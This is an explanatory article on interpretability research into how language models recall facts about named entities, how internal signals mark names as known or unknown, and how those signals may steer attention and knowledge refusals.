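# How language models' recognition of a name affects fact recall and refusal to answer

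## How a language model recalls a fact about a named entity

Large language models store facts about people, films, cities and other named things, but they store more about some than others, and they often give invented answers to questions about obscure names. Entity recognition is a model's capacity to distinguish, in its internal activations, names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. Researchers study whether this capacity causes a model to state a fact or decline to state one.

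When asked "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" and told to use one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, replies "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can find no definitive record of a sports figure of that name. Jordan is a known entity, meaning that the model answers test questions about him correctly, while Batkin is an unknown entity. The reply about Batkin is a knowledge refusal, which differs from a refusal to help with something harmful. The two questions differ only in the surname, so the difference in the replies must come from how the network processes the name.

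### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common name such as "Jordan" may be a single token, while a rare surname may take several. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it:

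x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum x is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

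Attention heads alone move information from one position to another. If "Basketball" is to come out at the end of the prompt because "Michael Jordan" stands in the middle of it, some head must carry the connection. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The attention weight from position r to an earlier position c is

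A(r, c) = exp(q_r · k_c / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_r · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and j runs over position r and everything before it. The weights from a given position therefore add up to 1. The head then adds to the residual stream at r the sum of A(r, c) · v_c · W_O over all c, where W_O is one more learned matrix.

The name's contribution to the answer is thus its value vector, which determines what information the head copies, multiplied by its attention weight, which determines how strongly the head copies it. If a head gives the token "Jordan" a weight of 0.20, and q · k / √d for that token rises by 1 while the others stay the same, the weight rises to about 0.40. The head then copies the same content from "Jordan" at about twice the strength. Since the model computes the key from the residual stream at "Jordan", anything that earlier layers write there, including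 a signal that the name is familiar, can in principle change the weight.

### From the name to the fact

The current account of factual recall goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a clean run, they recorded every activation. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the model likely to lose the answer, "Seattle". In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its clean value. If the right answer recovers, that activation matters to recall. Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching, and it has become a standard tool.

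Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name (the entity token), in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the entity token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts and output them when the model processes the end of a name.

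The following year, a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) filled in the order of events. Together they describe three steps.

The model first joins the parts of the name. "Jordan" by itself could refer to a country, a river or many different people. Attention heads in the early layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the entity token represents the whole name. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, credit this part of the account to Nanda's group.

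Early and middle MLP layers then add facts at the entity token, before the model has determined which fact to retrieve. Geva and colleagues translated the residual stream at the entity token into its 50 most probable words and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. For the American football player Joe Montana, the words included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly half. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The translation into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

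In the final step, attention heads in later layers, called attribute extraction heads, carry the requested fact from the entity token to the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues located this transfer by blocking attention, which means setting chosen attention weights to zero over a window of layers. Blocking the last position's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which states what kind of fact is wanted, cut the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the kind of fact wanted, such as which sport someone plays, before it receives anything decisive about the person named, such as Jordan.

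The heads do more than copy the most prominent word. When the correct answer was the top word in an attention layer's output, it had ranked on average only about 1,000th among the words readable at the entity token. This happened in 68.2% of queries to GPT-2. In the remaining third, no attention layer's output had the answer as its top word, and MLP layers at the last position evidently help produce it.

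Geva and colleagues analysed only queries that the model answered correctly, and the tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues likewise start from a run that predicts the fact. The three steps therefore describe successful recall. They don't explain what the same heads do when the early layers add nothing at the entity token, and this gap matters for Michael Batkin.

### How the account has held up

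Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, refer to a "canonical picture" made up of roughly these steps, and the order of the steps has held up especially well. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched activations between pairs of prompts in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, copying the state at "Japan" into the position of "France" in a question about capitals switched the output to the other country's answer in 90–100% of cases. Copying the state at the final position in those layers did so in only about 2.4% of cases. In late layers the pattern reversed. The kind of fact requested came to dominate the state at the final position 10 to 16 layers before the identity of the entity did. Most of Agarwal's eight prompt types don't involve named things (past tenses and plurals are among them), so the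 result is better evidence of a general pattern in these networks than of how they handle names specifically.

Where facts are stored seems to differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. The results for GPT and Llama models matched the earlier finding that facts are stored in early MLP layers, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did.

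Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the name before the model can answer, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models could stop processing the name early, on average after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. No single layer was enough, though. The necessary layers often had gaps between them, and for about four in five facts the search also found a deeper set that sufficed. This is hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any one middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. It is unclear whether a model ever uses the deeper sets without intervention, as Hochman and colleagues note, and the same is true of the recognition signals.

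Other papers describe additional routes. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall as the sum of contributions from several mechanisms. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines facts that change with time, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. When the prompt opens with a year, the year alters the state at the entity token, which later heads read. The final position also attends to the year directly. The two contributions add up, and most queries use both.

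Recalling a fact therefore involves more than the one layer and one attention head of the simple account. The part of that account on which the recognition hypothesis depends is better supported: information about the entity collects at the entity token in the first half of the network, and later attention heads read it from there. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar arrangement in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the family of open Google models used in most experiments on recognition.

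### Finding a signal and changing it

Whether a model refuses to answer depends partly on whether it is a base model or a chat model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it behaved as a base model, it continued with "Pickleball". This is a sensible continuation, because the name of a sport nearly always follows such words. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further on conversations, and developers use that training to discourage guesses. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which attributes better scores for factual accuracy to training examples that encourage refusals.

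To find out whether a model marks names as familiar, researchers need a way to pick one signal out of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Single neurons serve badly, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It converts a residual-stream vector x into a much longer list of numbers a(x), nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

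a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc),  x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The W and b terms are learned weights. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the number of non-zero entries. Each entry is a latent, with an activation, a_j, and a direction, d_j, which is its row in W_dec. Many latents respond to a recognisable concept, and Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma's latents for those that are active mostly on known or mostly on unknown entities.

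A latent that fires on unknown names may still do nothing. Steering tests for an effect by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

The SAE rebuilds x as a sum of directions, so adding αd_j amounts to raising latent j by α. The experimenter picks α, which can push the latent outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs. Activation patching avoids this problem because the patched value comes from a real prompt. A researcher can copy a latent's value from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt and see whether the refusal goes away. However, the rest of the residual stream still comes from the Batkin prompt, and no real prompt may produce that combination.

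### What makes a signal a gate

The claim is that recognition signals act as gates. A gate is a signal that controls how much another process affects the output, without carrying the answer itself. For example, an attention weight of 0.40 multiplies a value vector that might carry information about basketball, but the weight itself contains none of that information.

A mere correlate can look the same from outside. Famous names occur more often in training text than obscure ones, so a direction that tracked nothing but the frequency of words would also separate Jordan from Batkin. If changing that direction left both replies as they were, it would gate nothing, however well it sorted names. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, make the distinction finer by separating four claims about a signal:

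- Association: the signal tracks the concept.
- Control: changing the signal changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: values from ordinary inputs are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on the signal.

Steering a feature at high strength and seeing the model's behavior change is evidence that the feature can control that behavior. It does not show that the model normally uses the feature this way, because a large enough push may activate pathways that are otherwise idle. Calling a feature a gate in the working model implies that the model does normally use it.

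A gate also differs from a signal that carries the answer. Suppose we patch a signal from the Jordan prompt into the sport question about the tennis player Serena Williams. A signal that carries the answer should shift the reply towards basketball, whereas a gate should leave it at tennis, because her own facts are still at her name and the gate affects only how strongly the heads read them. The state that Agarwal moved from "Japan" to "France" clearly carried the answer, but it was the whole residual stream at the entity token, and a single direction within it could still be a gate. Under the gate hypothesis, opening the gate for Batkin should make the model confidently invent a sport, because it has no fact about his sport to read.

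### The argument in four premises

The hypothesis that joins recall to refusal rests on four premises:

1. The model carries a recognition signal, whose value at or after the entity token differs between known and unknown entities.
2. This signal sets how strongly later attention heads attend to the name, and so how much of what is stored there reaches the final position.
3. Chat models lean towards refusal by default: unless something intervenes, a question pushes them towards "I can't answer".
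4. The recognition signal suppresses that default.

If all four hold, the same mechanism explains both replies. "Michael Jordan" produces a strong recognition signal, the extraction heads retrieve his sport from the name, and the tendency to refuse is suppressed. "Michael Batkin" produces no such signal. The heads attend weakly to the name, which carries little information, and the model refuses by default.

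Some of these premises could be true without the others. A base model could have a recognition signal that directs attention and never refuse anything. A chat model could refuse by default and drop the refusal only once it has retrieved an answer, in which case familiarity with the name would play no part. The argument also assumes that "the signal" means the same thing throughout. The main evidence on attention comes from SAE latents in Gemma 2, whereas the main evidence on default refusal comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of feature interactions, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs treat the attention weights on a given prompt as fixed. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, they account for the information that moves between positions but not for why the model moved it. An attribution graph could therefore show a familiar name suppressing a refusal without showing any effect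 of that familiarity on attention.

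## Internal signals that mark an entity as known or unknown

The first premise of the gate hypothesis is that some signal inside the model differs between known and unknown entities. To look for one, researchers need names that a particular model knows and names that it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each entity had a few attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. The researchers turned these attributes into unfinished sentences ("The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by") and had the base versions of Gemma 2 complete them.

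Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded all other entities. Of those they kept, they used half to find the signals, 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

These labels describe a model's performance, so the same player can be unknown to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and known to the 9-billion one. They are also rough because, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, a model may guess attributes of an entity it knows nothing about, or know facts that none of the questions cover. For example, a model can guess a place's country from its German-sounding name, but not its elevation. Requiring two right answers filters out some lucky guesses, but discarding the borderline cases probably makes the two classes look further apart than they would across all names. A model may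 also fail to answer a particular question about an entity labeled "known". Films have six recorded attributes, and a model that gets the genre and the director right may still name the wrong screenwriter.

### Choosing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues then ran the prompts through Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2, and recorded each latent's activation at the entity token. A latent's firing rate f is the share of prompts on which its activation is above zero. Its separation score is the difference between two firing rates:

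s_known = f_known − f_unknown,  s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

If a latent fires on 70 of 100 known players and 10 of 100 unknown ones, its s_known is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent fires.

A latent that scores well on players might only track basketball fame. To find general signals, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type t and chose the latent whose lowest score was the highest:

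known-entity latent = argmax over (ℓ, j) of min over t of s_known(ℓ, j, t)

Here ℓ is the layer and j the latent, and the same rule with s_unknown gives the unknown-entity latent. An example with invented scores illustrates the effect:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Latent B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

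Latent A has the better average, but the rule selects latent B because A nearly fails on songs. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, since such a latent would not be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, this procedure selected latent 7957 in layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones. The best separation scores rise until about layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The latents that work for all four entity types are mostly in the middle layers, and the same pattern appears in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This position is consistent with the gate hypothesis, because the main attribute extraction heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 18 and 20, late enough for the latents to affect them. The latents come from a base model, so the signal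 does not depend on refusal training.

### How well the latents separate the classes

The known-entity latent fires on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men". Small changes to a famous name can activate the unknown-entity latent instead, as with "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" (for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine") and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues ran a more systematic test with 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, which the models should not know, although some of the titles may also occur in older text. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity latent fired on 6%, 22% and 13.4%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles triggered neither latent. The absence of a "known" signal is therefore different from the presence of an "unknown"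 signal, and researchers explaining refusal have to specify which of them matters.

Firing rates depend on the firing threshold. A common measure that avoids this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one class that a detector correctly flags against the share of the other class that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUROC is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a randomly chosen known entity against a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

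Che and Li re-tested the two Gemma latents on 800 entities from the test split. The known-entity latent reached an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745, which means the unknown-entity latent misranks about one in four pairs of a known and an unknown entity. Across 148 matched pairs of questions, the unknown-entity latent averaged 4.59 units higher on the unknown entity (0.93 standard deviations), while the known-entity latent averaged 7.98 units higher on the known entity (1.62 standard deviations). Known and unknown entities therefore differ on average, but the values for many individual names overlap.

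Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best single latent, in layer 31, reached an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). The signal again peaked in the middle of the network. Vicentino compared the latent with two probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. A logistic regression reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and a probe based on the difference between the average known and average unknown activations reached 0.859. These differences were not statistically significant. An SAE latent is thus useful because researchers can inspect and name it, not because it detects unknown entities better. The results also suggest that more than one direction carries information about familiarity, which matters when interpreting any experiment that changes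 a single latent and finds little effect.

### Familiar is not the same as real

The procedure for selecting detectors of unknown names uses real entities from Wikidata, so the detectors probably don't just respond to invented names. For example, Leo Barnhorst played professional basketball, but Gemma 2 2B knows nothing about him.

Other studies have labelled entities by whether they exist. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. This was an easy test because many of the names look invented. The length of the name's vector before any layer had processed it was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. Their comparison of common and obscure real entities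 is more informative. The output of a single attention head separated these with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model's internal signal varies with how well it knows a thing, even among things that exist.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 fabricated names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The main measure, which needed no labelled training data, was how far a model's activity was concentrated in a few neurons. It separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00, and famous from obscure real names with 0.96–1.00. A signal that tracked only whether the named person or place exists would have scored about 0.5 on the second comparison. Name length alone reached at most 0.68 for athletes, so it explains little of the result.

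With samples this small, a score somewhat above 0.5 could still be due to chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer each time, the top 5% of scores reached about 0.70–0.74. The scores with the real labels are well above that.

For the running example, this means that a model can fail to recognise Michael Batkin without carrying any information about whether he exists.

### Familiar is not the same as correct

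Recognizing a name is also different from predicting that the answer will be right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. The association between the two names helps a model say correctly that Obama studied in the city, but it can equally lead the model to say falsely that he was born there.

To measure the difference, they ran 12,293 Wikidata queries through Llama 3 8B and sorted the wrong answers by how much the model's output probabilities changed when they blocked attention to the name. They classed an error as driven by associations with the name if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. A probe on the activations at the entity token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91, but from errors driven by associations with an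 AUROC of only 0.65. The activations therefore indicate whether the model has associations with the name, but are a poor guide to whether an answer based on those associations will be correct.

Brzezinka's results also show a gap between recognition and recall. The smallest model separated famous from fabricated athletes almost perfectly, but it didn't answer correctly in all five attempts for any of the 42 famous ones. The three larger models answered correctly every time for 2, 10 and 19 of them. The grading was harsh, and in part penalised answers that a length limit had cut short. Under a more lenient standard the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33, so recall still rose steeply with model size while recognition stayed near its ceiling.

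To predict whether a model will answer correctly, researchers usually read its activations after it has processed the whole question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado et al., 2025) defines a "correctness direction" as the average activation at the final prompt token for questions the model goes on to answer correctly, minus the average for those it gets wrong. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent, separate from their entity-recognition latents, whose activation just before the answer begins predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It signals uncertainty about an answer, and on ordinary text it fires on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

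### Familiarity and the frequency of names

Recognition is much harder to separate from the frequency of a name. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a name occurs in training text. Page views alone separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the 0.91 of the probe inside the model. Queries about the least-viewed subjects produced unassociated errors 94% of the time, compared with 34% for the most-viewed.

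The training text of the Pythia models is public, so researchers can count how often a name occurs in it. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, compared real names with similar-sounding synthetic ones. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the training text, while the median synthetic name occurred at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe at the entity token separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90, and it did best just before the middle layers. Here "unknown" means that a name is nearly absent from the training data, not that the model fails every question about the entity. Because the rare names were also the invented ones, the comparison cannot show whether the probe picks up how often a name occurred or whether the entity is real.

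Ferrando and colleagues tested a narrower alternative, that the latents only track how predictable a token is from the words before it, as "Men" is after "12 Angry". Over a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between token probability and either latent. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity one. The first figure is weaker evidence against the alternative than it seems, because the latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any such correlation small. If the latent is treated as simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that tokens are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable where it fires. The test also measures predictability in context, which can be high for a rare name and low for a common one.

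Che and Li's comparison of aliases comes closer to separating familiarity from knowledge, because it holds the entity fixed and varies the name. For example, a question can refer to the same video game as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the more common name increased the known-entity latent's activation and raised answer accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. The latent therefore responds to the name in the prompt, not just to what the model has stored about the entity. But the model also retrieves facts less well from the rare name, so familiarity and usable knowledge still change together here too.

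The labelling rule has the same limitation, because names in the known class will generally be more common than names in the unknown class. To separate how common a name is from how much the model knows about it, researchers would need common names about which the model can answer no questions and rare names about which it can answer many.

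## How the signal changes attention to the entity's name

The second premise of the gate hypothesis is that the recognition signal sets how strongly later attention heads attend to the name. Before anyone looked for recognition latents, researchers had noticed that models attend more to a name when they are about to answer correctly. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in". They measured how much the name adds to the residual stream at the last position as the length of the vector A(r, c) · v_c · W_O, where r is the last position and c is a token of the name. For names of several tokens, they took the largest value.

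Accuracy rose with this contribution. When a larger model attended relatively more to a name than a smaller model did, often only the larger one gave the right year. A simple classifier given only the attention weights on the name predicted errors about as well as the model's probability for its own answer did. Combining the two usually worked better than using either alone, so the weights contain some information that the model's confidence does not.

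In all three models, a linear regression on the attention weights also predicted a player's popularity (the number of sites linked from the player's Wikidata entry), with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Attention, popularity and correctness rise together, and a correlation can't show which of them affects the others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left manipulating attention to future work. They also noted that "attention alone does not explain all failures", since the models sometimes attended to a name and still got the answer wrong.

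### Two heads that read facts from names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for the same difference in the attribute extraction heads of Gemma 2 2B. Two of these heads, L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 (layer 20, head 3), matter for players, films, cities and songs. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the words that L18H5 promotes most include "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while those for L20H3 include "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, both heads promote "Westfalen", the region it lies in. Some of the promoted words seem unrelated, such as "Lancaster" for Detmold.

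To trace how facts reach the answer, they used activation patching with pairs of prompts. One prompt names a known player ("LeBron James joined the", which the model continues with "Lakers") and the other an unknown one ("Wilson Brown joined the", where it prefers "Warriors"). They copied one activation at a time from the James run into the Brown run and computed

recovery = (logit of "Lakers" − logit of "Warriors", after the patch) / (the same difference in the James run)

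A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the difference is 6 in the James run and a patch brings it to 3 in the Brown run, the recovery is 0.5. The results matched the order of recall that earlier studies had found in other models.

Both L18H5 and L20H3 attend more to the entity token when the entity is known. The patching does not show that this difference matters, because it replaces a head's whole output, which is the attention weight multiplied by the value vector. If copying a head's output from the James run restores "Lakers", the reason may be that the head attended more to the name, that the name's value vector contained the team, or both.

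### How a direction at the name can change attention

An attention weight depends on the score q · k / √d, and the key k at the name is the residual stream there multiplied by a learned matrix, W_K. If something adds α units of a latent's direction d_j to the residual stream there, the key and the score change as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step that comes before each layer:

k_new = (x + αd_j) W_K = k + α d_j W_K

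score_new = score + α (q · d_j W_K) / √d

The change in the score is therefore proportional to α. Its sign depends on whether the direction, after multiplication by W_K, has a positive or negative dot product with the query. The same direction can raise the score in one head, lower it in another and have no effect in a third. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that recognition latents affect the extraction heads in this way.

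An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the name's score in one head is 4 and the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores add up to 20. The weight on the name is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20), or 54.6 / 74.6, which is 0.73. If the unknown-entity direction lowers the score to 2, the weight falls to 7.4 / 27.4, or 0.27. The head then copies the fact at just over a third of its former strength, and the other tokens receive the weight the name lost.

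If α = 100 lowers the score by 2, each unit of the direction lowers it by 0.02. At that rate, α = 5 would lower the weight only from 0.73 to 0.71.

The effect also depends on the starting point, as the same drop of 2 shows when the other tokens still contribute 20:

| Score before | Score after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

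If a head attends almost entirely to the name, or hardly at all, a recognition signal changes that attention little in absolute terms. The signal would therefore have its largest effect on heads that divide their attention between the name and the rest of the prompt.

### Steering attention up and down

To test the proposal, Ferrando and colleagues added the latents' directions to the residual stream at the entity token and measured how much later heads attended to the name. Adding the unknown-entity direction on prompts with known names lowered attention to the name, while adding the known-entity direction on prompts with unknown names raised it. The effects were strongest in the attribute extraction heads.

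Adding any large vector to the model's activations might change attention, whatever its direction represents. One control was therefore a random vector of the same length. This control is fairly weak, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random vector overlaps very little with any direction that a particular head responds to. Randomly chosen SAE latents are a stricter control, since the network itself writes and reads their directions.

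The statistical test compared each top latent with 10 random latents from the same layer, at the same α, over 100 prompts. It measured the change in attention to the name, averaged across all later heads. Each count in the table is the number of random latents, out of 10, from which the top latent differed significantly in the predicted direction.

| Model | α | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
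|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 7 | 10 |

The Llama result makes it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of Gemma, because both the model and its SAEs come from different developers. The exception is the top-ranked unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B, which barely lowered attention. The second-ranked one did pass the test against 9 of the 10 random latents, so the larger model also contains an "unknown" direction that can reduce attention. The top latent was selected for how well it separates known from unknown names across all four entity types, which is evidently a poor guide to how much a latent affects attention.

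These counts show how reliable the effect is, not how large it is. Across 100 prompts, even a small shift can be statistically significant, and the average over all later heads includes many that carry no facts. The controls could also be stricter. They are random SAE latents, most of which have nothing to do with names. Latents that mark a token as the end of a name, without marking the name as known or unknown, would be a better comparison because they might also change how extraction heads attend to that token.

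Large edits may disturb the keys in general, but a rough calculation suggests that this disturbance should be much milder in the attention experiments than in the refusal experiments. Ferrando and colleagues steered refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with an α of 400 to 550, which they estimate is about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. By that estimate, the α of 100 used in the attention experiments is between a third and a half of the vector's length. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer, so adding a large vector shrinks the original content. If the added direction is perpendicular to that content, an α of 100 shrinks it by about 5–11%, while adding a vector twice as long as the original shrinks it by 55%.

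One kind of latent raises attention to the name and the other lowers it, as the hypothesis predicts. If the edits simply damaged the key, attention would more likely move the same way in both cases.

### What a change in attention leaves open

The steering results are evidence that the recognition directions causally affect attention. The second premise also requires that the change in attention alters how much of the fact reaches the answer, which these experiments did not measure.

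Geva and colleagues found that the right answer becomes much less likely when the last position is blocked from attending to the name. But they set the attention weights to zero throughout a window of layers, whereas steering only reduces them, and a partial reduction may have no visible effect on the answer. If "Basketball" scores far higher than every other word, a third of the name's usual contribution could be enough to keep it the top answer, and attention heads that the signal does not affect may supply the fact anyway. Che and Li tested accuracy rather than attention. In a prompt that used an entity's rare alias, they set the known-entity latent to the value it takes for the common name, and the model's answers did not become more accurate.

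It is also uncertain whether the change in attention comes from the key. In Gemma 2 2B, a few layers separate the selected latents from the main extraction heads, and the MLPs in those layers process the altered residual stream at the entity token. Attention in those layers may also carry information from the altered state to the last position, which would change its query. The value vector changes too, so steering can alter what a head copies as well as how strongly. To isolate the key's effect, an experimenter would have to change the key while holding the query and value fixed, or break the attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

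Steering shows that the recognition direction can change attention to a name, but not how much of the usual gap in attention between "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Batkin" it accounts for. The residual stream at "Michael Jordan" contains a lot of information about basketball, and a question about sport may produce a query that matches this information directly. If so, Jordan would receive more attention than Batkin, whose name has no such information to match, even in a model with no recognition signal. A direct test would remove only the known-entity latent's ordinary activation at "Jordan" and measure how far attention falls towards the level for "Batkin".

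Raising the attention weight on the unknown name "Batkin" from 0.27 to 0.73 makes a head copy more of the name's value vector. But if that vector contains nothing about Batkin's sport, copying more of it can't produce a correct answer. The head may instead copy whatever the name suggests, such as a likely nationality.

An entity is labeled "unknown" when the model fails every test question about it, but the model may still have stored facts about some of these entities that its attention heads read too weakly to use. Measuring accuracy as well as attention while steering with the known-entity latent would test this. If the model has such facts, steering should correct a few of its wrong answers. If accuracy doesn't change, the low attention is probably a sign of missing facts rather than the reason for the failure.

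### Attention when the answer is wrong

The gate hypothesis holds that recognition controls attention. If so, a model should attend strongly to a familiar name both when it answers correctly and when it hallucinates (presents a false statement as fact).

Cheang and colleagues measured the name's attention contribution in Llama 3 8B, much as Yuksekgonul and colleagues had done in Llama 2. In the middle layers, this contribution was large for correct answers and for errors that the model drew from associations with the name, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. It was consistently smaller for other errors. This result partly follows from how they sorted the errors, because they used the effect of blocking attention to the name to decide which errors were driven by associations. Corrupting the residual stream at the name's tokens is a more independent check, and it also changed the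 output strongly for correct answers and association-driven errors, and weakly for other errors.

They also trained a classifier on the attention weights from the last position to the name. It separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but from association-driven errors with an AUROC of 0.58. In Mistral 7B the figures were 0.87 and 0.58. Attention to the name therefore indicates well whether the model is using stored information about the entity, but barely indicates whether the answer is true.

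This result is compatible with the earlier finding that attention predicts correctness, although Cheang and colleagues present it as a challenge. In Llama 3 8B, 7,381 of the 8,787 wrong answers (84%) were unassociated errors, so weak attention will flag most errors in a mixed set of questions. It works less well for famous names, because association-driven errors made up about 29% of errors for the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, compared with about 1% for the least-viewed.

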